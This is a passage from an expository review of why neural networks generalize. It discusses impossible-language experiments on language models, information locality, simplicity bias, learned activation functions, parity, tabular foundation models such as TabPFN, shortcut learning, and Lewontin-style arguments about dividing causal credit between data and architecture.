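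The fixed shuffle is different because anyone with the list of orders can reverse it and restore the English. A perfect predictor would therefore give each shuffled sentence the same probability as the original. Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, object that this language is still more complex, since it is in effect a different random language for each sentence length. This is true, but the added complexity is small because a list of orders for all lengths up to 80 tokens takes about 13,800 bits, less than two kilobytes. As with the fixed shuffle of pixels, the Kolmogorov complexity of the whole dataset hardly changes. The network may still need many examples to learn the list.

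Even–odd order avoids this problem because its rule is about as short as the rule for reversal and applies to every length. *Scaling Makes It Possible* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with GPT-2. Even–odd order raised perplexity by 30% and full reversal by only 1%, a difference that the length of the rule can't explain.

Bowers and Mitchell also argue that failure on some languages proves little, since the no-free-lunch theorems imply that every learner does badly on something. They give more weight to the finding that networks learn several humanly impossible languages almost as well as English, and conclude that networks can't be good models of human learners. That is a reasonable argument about people, but an explanation of generalization also has to account for which languages are hard for a network to learn, and the theorems don't identify them.

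### Beyond English

In *Anything Goes?* (2025), Yang, Aoyama and colleagues trained GPT-2 small on matching texts in 12 languages and on shuffled or reversed versions of each. In 11 of the 12, the natural version had lower average perplexity than every altered version at every stage of training. The exception was Italian, where swapping neighbouring tokens made no significant difference. But perplexity did not separate natural languages from altered ones across languages, since Russian, Turkish and Arabic had higher perplexity than English with its tokens shuffled in groups of three.

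Yang and colleagues then rearranged only the noun phrases in four languages, sometimes into orders that no known language uses, such as "books three the interesting". Perplexity was no higher than for the natural text, and often slightly lower. One likely reason is that the rearrangement removed exceptions, which make word order harder to predict. For example, English normally puts the number before the adjective but also allows "a beautiful five days". A different test measured whether a network gave higher probability to sentences in the order it was trained on. Networks trained on the unattested orders did worse on this test than those trained on natural text.

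Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025) failed to replicate this result in a larger study, *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*. They applied six alterations to nine languages and found that the natural version was easier to learn in 28 of 54 comparisons, about what chance would give. Some of these comparisons could hardly have shown much, because reversing a sentence, or swapping its first and third tokens, leaves most tokens next to the same neighbours. Swapping neighbouring tokens throughout made learning harder in eight of the nine languages. Still, most pairs of learning curves nearly coincided, even though the alterations included a fixed shuffle of whole sentences, which other researchers found much harder to learn than natural text. Ziv and colleagues split text only at spaces and used different training settings. They concede that such choices could affect the results, but argue that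 a real preference shouldn't be so fragile.

Subtler changes also have weak effects. Languages that put the verb before the object, like English, usually have prepositions, while those with the opposite order, like Japanese, usually have postpositions. In *Can Language Models Learn Typologically Implausible Languages?*, Xu, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2025) broke five such patterns one at a time, for instance by changing "in the house" to "the house in" and leaving the rest of English alone. Networks often learned these versions more slowly but reached similar performance on some measures. However, the software that rearranged the sentences made mistakes, which could themselves slow learning. In a manual check of the English training text, 59% to 96% of the swaps were correct, depending on the pattern.

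### Information locality

Kallini and colleagues suspected that the hard languages all separate words that help to predict each other. Natural languages tend to keep such words close together, a property known as information locality.

Locality can change while overall predictability stays the same. Suppose every sentence records two coin flips, x and y, and writes each result twice, as xxyy in one language and xyxy in another. A predictor that remembers all the earlier letters has 2 bits of uncertainty per sentence in either language. A predictor that knows its position but remembers only the previous letter still has 2 bits in the first language, because the second and fourth letters repeat the ones before them. In the second language it has 4 bits, because the previous letter gives no information about the next one.

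Someya, Svete and colleagues (2025), in *Information Locality as an Inductive Bias for Neural Language Models*, measured this idea with m-local entropy, the average uncertainty about a language's next symbol given only the m − 1 symbols before it. They made 123 altered versions of a collection of newspaper sentences, using only reversible rules that preserved sentence length, so a perfect predictor would do equally well on all of them. The original English had a 4-local entropy of 2.92. Reversal raised it only to 2.98, even–odd order to 3.76, and the fixed shuffle to 4.60. This measure accounted for about 92% of the variation in test performance, both for transformers and for LSTMs, an older type of network that reads one token at a time and keeps a running memory.

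Someya and colleagues found the same relation in 225 artificial languages they generated at random, so it doesn't depend on English or on one set of shuffles. They acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. For example, a shuffle that lowers locality also breaks up phrases.

Shuffling GPT-2's tokens can also break up words, because the tokens are often fragments. Scattering the pieces of "bookshelf" ("books", "he" and "lf") damages vocabulary as well as word order. In *Vocabulary Shapes Cross-Lingual Variation of Word-Order Learnability in Language Models*, Mayer Martins, Jumelet and colleagues (2026) therefore moved only whole words. They worked with ten European languages and varied the order gradually from the original, through complete irregularity, to full reversal. Prediction got worse as the order became more irregular and recovered almost fully towards reversal. Shuffling fragments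 instead of words did more harm, especially in languages such as Finnish that build long words from many parts, so the earlier experiments probably overstated the effect of word order alone. Languages with freer word order, such as Czech, were no more robust as a group than English or French. The structure of a language's vocabulary predicted its robustness better.

### A preference for local languages, but no limit

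A transformer's design does not obviously favour nearby words. Attention can access all earlier tokens equally easily, and the network has to learn what distance means from numbers that encode each token's position. Kallini and colleagues' main results held when they removed those numbers.

McInnerney, Storks and colleagues (2026), in *Informational Antilocality and the Locality Bias in LLMs*, tested the extent of the preference for local structure. They built languages of six symbols by interleaving several independent streams, much as xyxy interleaves xx and yy. In each language, the k preceding symbols gave no information about the next one, with k ranging from 1 to 8. The control languages contained the same streams one after another. GPT-2 came within 1% of the best possible result on every interleaved and control language, but it learned the interleaved ones more slowly, and the delay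 generally grew with k.

The delay appeared even though all relations in each interleaved language span the same distance, so it cannot be due to a network getting more practice with short-range relations, which are more common in ordinary text. The delay did not appear in DeBERTa, a transformer that fills in hidden tokens using the text on both sides. This suggests that the preference comes from predicting text from left to right rather than from the transformer architecture itself, although the two models also encode position differently.

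If the preference is only a difference in learning speed, more training might remove it. Jia and colleagues further trained larger models on the altered English. The table shows the resulting percentage increase in perplexity over the matching control.

| Alteration | GPT-2 (0.1 billion weights) | Qwen2.5 (0.5 billion) | Qwen2.5 (7 billion) | Qwen2.5 (14 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial reversal | 9.9 | 5.5 | 4.7 | 2.9 |
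| Counting words | 32.9 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Even–odd | 30.3 | 13.3 | 12.1 | 10.1 |
| Fixed shuffle | 58.3 | 21.8 | 22.5 | 17.0 |
| Random shuffle | 83.9 | 33.6 | 39.4 | 39.3 |

They credit the improvement to model size, which they think lets models rely on meaning instead of grammar. Earlier training explains the figures at least as well. The Qwen models had already learned from 18 trillion tokens of ordinary text, so they may mainly have had to learn to undo the alteration. Most of the improvement on the fixed shuffle came between GPT-2 and a Qwen model only about four times its size. Among the Qwen models, which all had the same amount of earlier training, the gap stayed near 22% up to 7 billion weights. Even the largest model still did worse on the nonlocal languages.

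Chomsky's critics can point to a graded preference that remains when overall predictability is held constant, which shows that networks do not learn all languages equally easily. His defenders can reply that this preference doesn't follow the boundary between possible and impossible human languages, since reversal and counting rules make learning only slightly harder. Where that boundary lies is also uncertain. *Language Re-generation* (2026) notes that the experimental evidence from people is limited, and that an often-cited study by Smith and Tsimpli concerned a single individual.

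### Languages shaped by their learners

Unlike photographs, languages may change to suit their learners. Each generation learns its language anew, and people may drop or alter whatever they find hard to remember. If so, the locality that helps networks learn language could be a product of human memory.

Futrell and Hahn (2025), in *Linguistic structure from a bottleneck on sequential information processing*, provide evidence that languages are well suited to limited memory. They use a quantity called predictive information, the amount of information about the past that a predictor needs in order to predict the future as well as possible. If h_n is the uncertainty about the next symbol given the n − 1 symbols before it, and h is the uncertainty that remains however much context one has, then

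E = (h₁ − h) + (h₂ − h) + (h₃ − h) + …

Suppose the uncertainty in one language is 4 bits without context, 3 bits with one letter of context, and 2 bits with two or more. Then E is 2 + 1 = 3 bits. In a second language, the uncertainty stays at 4 bits until three letters of context are available, then drops to 2, so E is 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 bits. With enough context, both languages are equally predictable, but predicting the second takes more memory.

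Real languages had low predictive information at several levels. In all 61 languages tested, the sounds within words scored lower than roughly pronounceable scrambled versions. Word endings in five languages and pairs of adjectives and nouns in 12 also scored lower than most rearranged alternatives. Among the possible orders of determiner, number, adjective and noun, those with lower predictive information tend to be more common across the world's languages (a correlation of −0.69). A language and its mirror image have the same predictive information, which fits the finding that reversing a language hardly affects how well networks learn it. The measure therefore can't explain features that depend on direction, such as the tendency to mention familiar things first.

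These comparisons show that languages suit learners with little memory, but they don't show that such learners shaped them. Futrell and Hahn leave the cause open. Candidates include memory limits in learning and pressure for efficiency in conversation. Morten Christiansen and Nick Chater argue that memory plays a role because it fades so fast that people must process speech in chunks as it arrives. Ferrer-i-Cancho (2015) writes in *A commentary on "The Now-or-Never Bottleneck"* that statistical studies of language support Christiansen and Chater's prediction that most relations between words are local.

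More direct evidence comes from iterated learning, in which each learner's output becomes the next learner's training data. In *Sequence Memory Constraints Give Rise to Language-Like Structure through Iterated Learning* (2017), each participant studied a set of sequences and then tried to recall them. The task involved neither language nor communication, yet over successive participants the sequences developed statistical properties like those of language. The result shows that memory limits can produce such structure, but not that they did so in any actual language.

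Even a weak bias in each learner could remove most nonlocal constructions from a language over many generations. If every generation dropped 2% of the nonlocal constructions it inherited and added no new ones, about 13% would remain after 100 generations. Ziv and colleagues suggest including network learners in models of this kind, because small differences in learning might grow over time.

This history can explain the match even if the human bias differs from the network's. People may favour local languages because memory fades, while GPT-2 may favour them because it predicts from left to right. Futrell and Hahn also cite a result that processes with more predictive information take more parameters and more data to learn, so a language shaped by people's limited memory should suit many other kinds of learner. Locality would therefore help networks learn even if Bowers and Mitchell are right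 that networks lack children's biases. It evidently doesn't replace everything a child brings to the task, since language models need many orders of magnitude more text.

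## Tables, shortcuts and other tasks where a simplicity bias can fail

Locality helps networks learn from photographs and text, but many datasets have no neighbouring pixels or words. If networks also learn from those datasets, they may have a more general bias. Goldblum and colleagues argue that this bias is a preference for low Kolmogorov complexity, which suits nearly every dataset people care about because real data are compressible. Other researchers have looked for and found several tasks on which the networks' preference for simple functions hurts performance.

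### The case for one general bias

Goldblum and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on tabular data, which it was not designed for. They used tables on subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays, and turned each row into a small image whose pixels held the row's values. Neighbouring pixels in these images have no special relation, so the network's built-in locality does not help. The network still predicted the labels of new rows well.

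To explain this, they use a bound of the kind Wilson discusses, which depends on the compressed size of the trained network. Suppose the network compresses to 2,000 bits and makes errors on 10% of 50,000 training rows. With 99% probability, its true error rate is then at most

10% + √((2,000 × ln 2 + ln 100) / (2 × 50,000)) ≈ 22%.

Guessing between two equally common classes would be right 50% of the time. For the real tables, bounds of this kind accounted for most of the networks' performance. The bounds show that a preference for short descriptions can be enough for fairly good predictions, but not that it gives the best predictions available.

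Language models provide a second line of evidence. The probability GPT-3 gave to a number sequence fell exponentially with the length of the arithmetic expression needed to generate it. GPT-3 could have picked up this preference from its training text, so Goldblum and colleagues also tested GPT-2 with random weights. They had it produce sequences of 100 binary symbols and measured the complexity of each by the length of the shortest block that gives the sequence when repeated. The average length was 98.36 for coin flips, 98.00 for the untrained network and 60.81 for the trained one.

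By this measure, training accounts for nearly all of the preference. But an average can hide a strong preference for a few very simple sequences. For example, a source that repeated one symbol 100 times in 0.4% of cases, and produced coin flips otherwise, would have about the same average as the untrained network, even though coin flips alone would almost never produce such a sequence.

### Searching for better activation functions

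A unit's activation function is the nonlinear function it applies to its weighted sum. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) build on their 2024 finding that typical networks' simplicity bias depends heavily on one such function, the ReLU. Mingard and colleagues found that tanh networks with small weights also favoured simple functions, so ReLUs are not the only source of the bias.

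If the activation function controls the bias, one can search for the function that best suits a dataset. Teney and colleagues represented each candidate function as about 50 evenly spaced points joined by straight lines, so it could take almost any shape. In an inner loop, they trained a network from random weights on part of the training data, with the activation function fixed. In an outer loop, they adjusted the heights of the points to reduce the error on the rest of the training data. Each round used new starting weights and a new split of the data, which kept the function from becoming specialized to one set of weights. They then froze the function and trained new networks with it in the usual way.

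The search improved image classification very little. When it started from a ReLU, it ended close to the GeLU, a smoothed ReLU that is already widely used. When it started from a flat line, it found wave-like functions that did about as well.

Teney and colleagues then changed only the form of the answer. The network had to output the number of the class, from 0 to 9, as a single value, and an answer counted as correct if the nearest class number was the right one. The test accuracies of fully connected networks, in per cent, were these:

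| Activation function | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 76.7 | 73.9 | 42.9 | 16.1 |
| Learned on the same dataset | 79.7 | 75.1 | 54.1 | 22.6 |
| Learned on SVHN | 61.0 | 73.2 | 54.1 | 19.2 |

The new task uses the same images and classes as ordinary classification, and a list of ten numbers converts one task into the other, so the Kolmogorov complexity hardly changes. The new task is harder for a network with a smooth output, probably because an output that moves gradually from 0 to 9 passes through the numbers of eight unrelated classes. On this task, the more accurate networks also computed more complex functions, as measured by how much their output rises and falls along straight lines between training images. In ordinary classification, accuracy showed no clear relation to this measure of complexity.

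The last row of the table shows that the learned functions are not better in general. The one that gained 11 percentage points on SVHN lost almost 16 on MNIST.

The largest gains came on 22 algorithmic tasks, such as adding two numbers and giving the remainder after division by 27. After training on 80% of all input pairs, small ReLU networks averaged 19.9% accuracy on the remaining pairs. A single activation function, learned on all 22 tasks together, raised the average to 61.5%. On the addition task, a learned activation function made training about ten times faster and nearly eliminated grokking, the long delay between fitting the training set and predicting well. Teney and colleagues conclude that grokking results from a mismatch between the task and the network's bias.

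*Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) follows up with a similar search on small GPT-2-style transformers. The new versions learned four-digit addition two to three times faster than the standard one. However, a version tuned for one algorithmic task seldom helped with others unless they were closely related, and many did worse than the standard transformer. For text and code, the gains were small, typically about half a percentage point in predicting the next token of children's stories, and versions tuned for one kind of text or code worked about equally well on the others. The standard transformer therefore seems close to a good design for language but far from one for arithmetic.

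Teney and colleagues present these results as a challenge to the view that one architecture can be best for a vast range of tasks. The results do not contradict Goldblum and colleagues' bounds, which show that a general bias can beat guessing by a wide margin. The searches show that a more specific bias can improve on a general one, by a large amount for arithmetic.

Goldblum and colleagues also propose choosing the model automatically when different tasks need different models. If one uses 20,000 held-out examples to pick the best of 100 million models, there is a 99% probability that the chosen model's measured error rate will be within 3.4 percentage points of its true error rate. They also combined a small convolutional network with a large vision transformer and penalized use of the transformer. The combination matched the better of the two on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but fell about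 three points short on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR with 100 classes. These results show that automatic selection can find a suitable bias with little loss of accuracy. They don't show that one bias suits every task, since the choice depends on each task's data.

### Parity: a short program that networks find hard

The parity function outputs whether the number of ones in its input is odd. A program can compute it by starting with the answer "no" and reversing the answer each time it reads a one. The program needs only a few lines of code for inputs of any length, so parity is among the simplest functions by Kolmogorov complexity.

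Parity, whether an input has an odd or even number of ones, is among the hardest functions for a network to learn. As in the hierarchies that Cagnetta and colleagues' deep networks failed to learn, the separate parts of the input give gradient descent little signal. For example, of the four three-bit inputs that start with 1, two have an odd number of ones and two have an even number, so a network that uses only the first bit predicts parity no better than one that uses none.

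When the target is the parity of an unknown subset of 21 bits, slightly more than 21 random examples usually contain enough information to identify the subset. Each example gives one linear equation in 21 unknowns, which record whether each bit belongs to the subset, and a learner can solve these equations. By Simon and colleagues' sum rule, a very wide fully connected network with fixed features needs more than half a million examples to learn the parity of all 21 bits. The equation solver needs far fewer because it searches only among parities.

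Parity is complex for a network because of the parts the network is made of. A single unit with a cosine activation function can compute it for any number of bits, because

cos(π(x₁ + x₂ + … + x_d))

is 1 if the number of ones is even and −1 if it is odd. With one layer of ReLUs, a network that works from the same sum has to build a zigzag out of straight pieces, and the number of pieces grows with the number of bits. Changing the activation function can therefore turn a complicated function into a simple one.

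This does not guarantee that training would find the right weights for the cosine unit. But parity is addition modulo 2, and for addition with larger moduli, Teney and colleagues found activation functions that resemble sine waves and greatly speed up learning.

A network can also fail to learn a short program because the program takes too many steps to run. Goldblum and colleagues acknowledge that transformers do a limited amount of computation per input, so they cannot run many simple algorithms that would generalize well. Evidence that real data have low Kolmogorov complexity is therefore not enough to predict that a network will learn them.

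### Why trees did better than networks on tables

Tables are the best-known practical data on which neural networks have struggled. The traditional alternative is a decision tree, which applies a series of tests to single columns, such as whether the applicant is over 40, and gives a prediction at the end of each path. Most of the successful tree methods add up the predictions of many trees. The resulting function is flat between the thresholds used in the tests and jumps at them.

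Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022), in *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?*, found that tree-based models were still the best method for medium-sized tables, even after an extensive search for good network settings. By altering the tables to see what widened or narrowed the gap, they identified two causes. Networks had trouble learning irregular target functions, and their invariance to rotations of the data hurt their performance, particularly when many columns were uninformative.

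To see why rotation matters, suppose a table has two columns, age and income, and the label depends only on whether age is above 40. A decision tree can represent this rule with one split. If we replace the columns with their sum and difference, which rotates and rescales the data, the rule involves both columns, and a tree can only approximate it with a staircase of many splits. A fully connected network does equally well before and after a rotation, because of the symmetry that Li and colleagues analysed. It therefore gains nothing from age having its own column and has to learn the useful direction from examples. Each irrelevant column adds more directions to search. *Back To The Roots* (2023) gives the same explanation for why trees should beat networks on particle-physics data with many uninformative columns.

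Teney and colleagues tested whether a different bias would close the gap. On 16 tables, ordinary ReLU networks were usually less accurate than trees, but networks with learned activation functions were about as accurate as trees. Networks that learned a separate function for each input column did best and sometimes beat the trees. Their outputs had sharp steps at particular values of single columns, much like a tree's.

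The best level of complexity varied between tables. On some, low complexity was best and ReLU networks did nearly as well as any other network, but on others more complex functions were clearly more accurate. Tables have little in common except their format, so a single bias is unlikely to suit them all.

### Learning a bias from invented tables

Since then, networks have overtaken trees on many benchmarks, largely because researchers learned to train a suitable bias into them. TabPFN, described in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (2025), is a transformer trained on a huge number of artificial tables. For each table, a program randomly chooses the number of rows and columns and draws a random graph of causes and effects. It then sends random noise through the graph, applying a random function at each connection, and takes the table's columns and labels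 from the resulting values.

During this training, the transformer receives some rows with their labels and learns to predict the labels of others. Afterwards, it can do the same for a real table in a single pass, without changing its weights. Because it was trained on so many tables, its predictions approximate Bayesian ones. The program that generates the tables acts as the prior, so whoever writes the program chooses the inductive bias.

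This makes it possible to change the bias without changing the network's design. In *Shaping the Prior*, Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues (2026) trained the same small transformer on 40,000 artificial tables from each of several generators, then tested it on real tables. They measured success by ROC-AUC, which for two classes is the probability that the model ranks a random member of one class above a random member of the other, so guessing scores 0.5.

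| Source of relations in the artificial tables | 21 TabArena datasets | 31 OpenML datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Random networks (first TabPFN generator) | 0.576 | 0.519 |
| Random networks and trees (TabICL-v1) | 0.636 | 0.575 |
| More varied relations and columns (TabICL-v2) | 0.791 | 0.724 |
| Several kinds of relation mixed within each table | 0.834 | 0.823 |

The last generator is their own. The architecture, the number of training steps and the real tables were the same throughout, so the artificial tables caused the improvement from near-chance performance to 0.83. The released models train for much longer, and their scores might depend less on the choice of generator.

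It is less clear which kind of similarity between artificial and real tables matters. Bouadi and colleagues compared a fuller version of their generator with TabICL-v2 on four real datasets. The fuller generator's tables had slightly more realistic correlations between columns but less realistic values within columns, and its overall similarity score was only about 0.01 higher. That difference is too small to explain much of the gains in accuracy.

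Which method does best currently depends on the kind of table. *Beyond IID* (Purucker et al., 2026) compared 11 methods on 142 datasets. Pretrained networks were competitive or better on most kinds of data with up to 100,000 training rows. Trees and ordinary networks still led on larger tables and on grouped ones, where the test rows come from groups absent from the training data, such as a new hospital. Grouped tests require more than generalization in the usual sense, because the new rows come from a different source.

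Prior Labs, the developer of TabPFN, has since adjusted its artificial tables to include more groups, more columns and columns with many categories. According to its paper *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), the strongest version ranks first of 89 methods on the TabArena benchmark and wins 96% of comparisons with the best method that isn't pretrained on other tables. That method is also a neural network, so trees no longer lead on TabArena even among conventional methods. Tuned conventional networks remain ahead on grouped data, very large tables and predictions about later periods. *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* (2026) also found no advantage for the pretrained models.

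The new version's bias comes from the way its input is encoded as well as from artificial tables. The input includes each value's rank within its column, which stays the same after taking the logarithm of income, for example. Decision trees are also unaffected by such a change, because their splits depend only on the order of the values. The input also encodes each value with sine and cosine waves, which makes small differences easier to detect. Prior Labs introduced these changes together with the new artificial tables and a wider network, so it is impossible to tell how much each contributed.

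### Shortcuts: when the simplest feature is the wrong one

A simplicity bias can also lead a network to the wrong rule on data that otherwise suit that bias. In a well-known example of shortcut learning, a network has to distinguish water birds from land birds, and most of the water birds in the training photographs have water behind them. The background predicts the label fairly well and is easier to learn than the shape of the bird. A network that relies on the background will generalize to new photographs from the same source but fail on a duck in a field. The people using the network wanted a rule that also works on photographs from elsewhere.

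Teney and colleagues trained networks on images made of an MNIST digit next to a CIFAR10 photograph, both of which predicted the label. A ReLU network relied on the digit and scored no better than chance when only the photograph was informative. A network with a different activation function made more use of the photograph, but with enough training it went back to relying mainly on the digit. To find this function, the researchers needed validation images in which only the photograph predicted the label, because they could not have determined from the original training data which half the network should use.

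More training data can also change which feature a network uses. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain this by treating learning as compression. To send someone the labels of N images, one can first send a rule and then the corrections it requires. The total cost in bits is

(bits to describe the rule) + N × (average bits per label, given the rule).

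One test of the idea used coloured handwritten digits, where the task is to tell whether a digit is below or above 5. The network should learn the digit's shape, but its colour is a simple shortcut that is only partly reliable. Each image also carries a small watermark, which helps to predict the label but requires memorizing many patterns. The colour and the watermark can both mislead when conditions change. The next table uses invented numbers to show how the feature that a simplicity bias favours depends on the number of images.

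| Rule | Bits for the rule | Bits per label | Total, 1,000 images | Total, 10,000 images | Total, 1 million images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 50 | 0.6 | **650** | 6,050 | 600,050 |
| Shape | 1,000 | 0.1 | 1,100 | **2,000** | 101,000 |
| Shape and watermark | 10,000 | 0.02 | 10,020 | 10,200 | **30,000** |

With these numbers, shape starts to give a lower total than colour at 1,900 images, and adding the watermark starts to lower the total at 112,500. Between these points, a learner that minimizes the total uses shape, the reliable feature. More data therefore first makes the learner drop the colour shortcut and later makes it add the watermark, an unreliable feature that was too complex to be worth learning with fewer images.

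Marty and colleagues trained networks on different numbers of images. To find out which feature each network used, they shuffled one feature at a time among the test images and measured the loss of accuracy. The networks switched features at close to the predicted training set sizes, with a correlation of 0.976 across many versions of the task. They stopped using colour with fewer images when it was less reliable, and needed more images to start using the watermarks when there were more patterns to memorize. The switches were gradual, however, whereas in the theory the learner drops one feature completely when it adopts another. Real features are also rarely as easy to separate as the colour and shape of these digits.

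Marty and colleagues estimated a rule's complexity by training a network on data where only one feature was informative and adding up its excess prediction error until it had learned the rule. The theory starts from Kolmogorov complexity, but by this measure a rule is simple if this kind of network learns it from few examples, so parity would be complex despite its short program. The result shows that how quickly a network learns each feature on its own predicts which one it will use when several are available. It also suggests that varying the training conditions is another way to counter shortcuts, besides collecting more of the same data. The shortcut would then predict the label less well, so the network should need fewer examples to abandon it.

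## Whether the two explanations compete, and why bias and world match

When a network mistakes a duck in a field for a land bird, the error can be attributed either to the misleading backgrounds in the training photographs or to the network's reliance on them. Changing either would probably have prevented the mistake. Successful generalization can likewise be attributed to the structure of the world or to the learner's simplicity bias, and the right answer depends on what one compares the success with.

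### What each comparison explains

An explanation of why one thing happened rather than another has to cite a difference between the two cases. Inception predicted new CIFAR10 labels well after training on true labels, but no better than guessing after training on random ones. The network was the same both times, so the data must explain the gap in performance. Inception also predicted new labels better than a fully connected network trained on the same true labels, and a difference between the networks must explain that gap.

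The result of each comparison still depends on which learner or labels are held fixed. An unbiased learner scores about 10% whether the labels are true or random, so true labels help only a learner whose bias suits them. On random labels, Inception and the other network both score about 10%, so Inception's design gives it no advantage there.

When we ask why Inception succeeds at all, we don't specify an alternative. It could have failed because the labels were random or because it had no useful bias, so a full answer has to mention both the structure in the labels and the network's bias. Mingard and colleagues credit both, and Batterman and Woodward accept that SGD may have a helpful preference, so on this question the two sides differ mostly in emphasis.

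### Can one divide the credit?

How much each cause appears to contribute depends on which is changed first. An unbiased learner trained on random labels gets 10% accuracy. Switching to Inception changes nothing, and then switching to true labels adds about 76 percentage points, so the whole gain seems to come from the data. In the opposite order, the true labels add nothing and Inception adds the 76 points, so the whole gain seems to come from the network.

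Geneticists know this problem from arguments about genes and environment. In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (first published in 1974), Lewontin (2006) distinguishes alternative causes from interacting ones. When causes are alternatives, the task is to find which one was at work. Interacting causes produce the result together. When two bricklayers work on the same wall, a count of the bricks each has laid gives their shares of the work. But if one of them only prepares mortar for the other, comparing the amount of mortar with the amount of brick says nothing about who contributed more.

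Scientists often try to get around this with analysis of variance, which divides up the variation in the results instead of the results themselves. Lewontin objected that the shares depend on which cases are common in the sample. Ivan's CIFAR10 results can illustrate this. His convolutional network scored 88.9% on the original photographs and 57.3% on the shuffled ones, while his fully connected network scored 59.3% on both. The table compares three hypothetical collections of runs that have these four accuracies and differ only in how common each network and each kind of photograph is. It gives the percentage of the variation in accuracy that analysis of variance assigns to each source. "Interaction" is the part that it can't assign to the network or the data alone.

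| Runs in the collection | Network | Data | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half convolutional, half shuffled | 28 | 36 | 36 |
| 90% convolutional, half shuffled | 7 | 84 | 9 |
| Half convolutional, 10% shuffled | 80 | 10 | 10 |

The data's share ranges from 10% to 84%, although the networks and photographs work exactly the same way in every row. Northcott, who extends Lewontin's critique, likewise considers analysis of variance a poor measure of the strength of causes.

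Lewontin allowed that the shares are meaningful in one case, when the effects simply add up, so that a change in the data makes the same difference to every network. Valle Pérez and colleagues' results come close to this. Moving from MNIST to CIFAR10 raised the test error by 29.7 percentage points for their convolutional network and by 31.0 for their fully connected one, while the choice of network never made a difference of more than 2.1 points. Within that range, it is fair to say that the dataset mattered more. But Ivan's shuffle shows that the effects don't add up everywhere, so a small interaction within a narrow range can't be assumed to hold outside it.

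Lewontin recommended replacing shares with what geneticists call the norm of reaction, a table or curve that gives the outcome for every combination of genotype and environment. Simon and colleagues' error formula does much the same for very wide networks by giving the expected error for any combination of eigenvalues and target function. It predicts how the error would change if someone changed the network or the task, which is usually what people want to know, but it doesn't divide the credit between them.

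### Where the accounts really disagree

Two explanations compete if they make incompatible claims, and researchers disagree about the source of some regularities. For example, the local pattern of sensitivity in image generators could come from their convolutional design or from the pixel statistics of the photographs. Lukoianov and colleagues helped decide between these explanations by adding a faint W to the photographs. If the design alone were responsible, the pattern should have stayed the same, but it changed.

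Researchers also disagree about how general the useful bias is. Goldblum and colleagues defend a general bias. If they mean that this bias is close to the best available for nearly every task, their view conflicts with Batterman and Woodward's domain-specific view.

Wilson defends a middle position, in which a very flexible learner has only soft preferences and the data determine how far it follows them. He fitted polynomials to three sets of points that differed in complexity. On every problem and at every training set size, a 15th-order polynomial with a penalty that increased with the order of each term did at least as well as both a 2nd-order polynomial and an unpenalized 15th-order one. He also cites work on networks that favour a symmetry without requiring it. These networks did about as well as networks with the symmetry built in when the symmetry was exact, as with the rotation of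 molecules, and much better when it was approximate or absent. Vision transformers have little built-in shift symmetry, but after training they can respond even more consistently to shifted images than convolutional networks, because practical details of convolutional networks disturb their symmetry.

These examples show that a soft preference can do little harm when it is wrong. But someone still had to decide to penalize high-order terms or to favour rotations, so the examples don't show that the choice of preference is unimportant. The dispute about generality is about how much accuracy a single learner loses across many domains, compared with learners designed for each. Teney and colleagues' searches suggest that standard networks lose little on images and text but a lot on arithmetic.

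### The missing theorem

Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that even if everyone agreed that networks prefer simple functions and that these functions predict well, this would not explain why simple functions predict well. Classical theory does explain this, they say, because it proves a connection between simplicity and generalization.

In the classical theorems, simplicity means the low capacity of a class of functions, and the individual functions can be arbitrarily complex. For example, suppose someone writes down 1,000 functions before seeing any data, choosing every output by a coin toss. Almost certainly, none of these functions has any pattern. Yet by the bound for finite classes, with 95% probability, every function in the list that fits 100 random examples has a true error rate of at most about 10%.

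Conversely, a class of functions that is easy to describe can have infinite capacity. The functions sin(αx) have only one adjustable number, α. But if the sign of sin(αx) determines the label of x, there are sets of points of any size that these functions can label in every possible way.

Classical guarantees bound the gap between training error and true error. They do not ensure that any function in the class will fit, and most likely none of the 1,000 random functions would. Explaining a low true error therefore also requires explaining why the class contains a good function, which depends on the world. Sterkenburg and colleagues accept this, but argue that the advice to use a small class is sound without assuming that the world is simple.

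This reasoning doesn't apply to networks that can fit any labels. According to Sterkenburg and colleagues, researchers who offer the newer explanations start with a preference among functions that fit the data, such as a preference for low norm, and interpret it as a preference for simplicity. These researchers then treat the preference as a good one, although no comparable theorem shows that it is.

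Noisy labels sharpen the contrast. If a random 10% of labels are wrong, in both the training data and new examples, even the best function disagrees with 10% of new labels. A network that fits every training label has zero training error, so the gap between its training error and true error is at least 10 percentage points. More data can't reduce the gap below that level, whereas the classical guarantees for small classes keep tightening as data grows.

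### Simple in which language?

Sterkenburg and colleagues also object that the simplicity of a single function depends on how one describes it. For Kolmogorov complexity, the usual reply is that changing the programming language makes little difference for long objects, but this assumes that one chooses the languages before the object. For any object, such as the 128-bit string that describes a seven-bit Boolean function, one can design a language with a one-letter command that prints it.

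Norms have a similar problem, because the predictions of the smallest-norm solution depend on the units of the inputs. Suppose a linear model has to predict a price from an object's length and width. The only training example is 1 metre long and 1 metre wide and has a price of 2. The smallest-norm solution gives both inputs a weight of 1. Recording the width in decimetres instead changes the inputs to 1 and 10, and the smallest-norm weights to about 0.02 and 0.2. For a new object that is 1 metre long and has almost no width, the predicted price falls from 1 to about 0.02.

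A network's design also acts as a language. Parity takes a single unit in a network with cosine activations but many linear pieces in a ReLU network. An explanation of why simple functions predict well therefore has to cover why functions that are simple *in a particular language* do so, and the choice of language is part of the inductive bias.

### Replies to the objection

Wilson can reply that a theorem about individual functions does exist. Before seeing the data, give each function h a prior probability P(h), with the probabilities adding up to at most 1. Then allow each function a probability of δ·P(h) of having a misleadingly low training error. These allowances add up to at most δ. A function with a smaller allowance needs a wider margin of error, and the result is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every function satisfies

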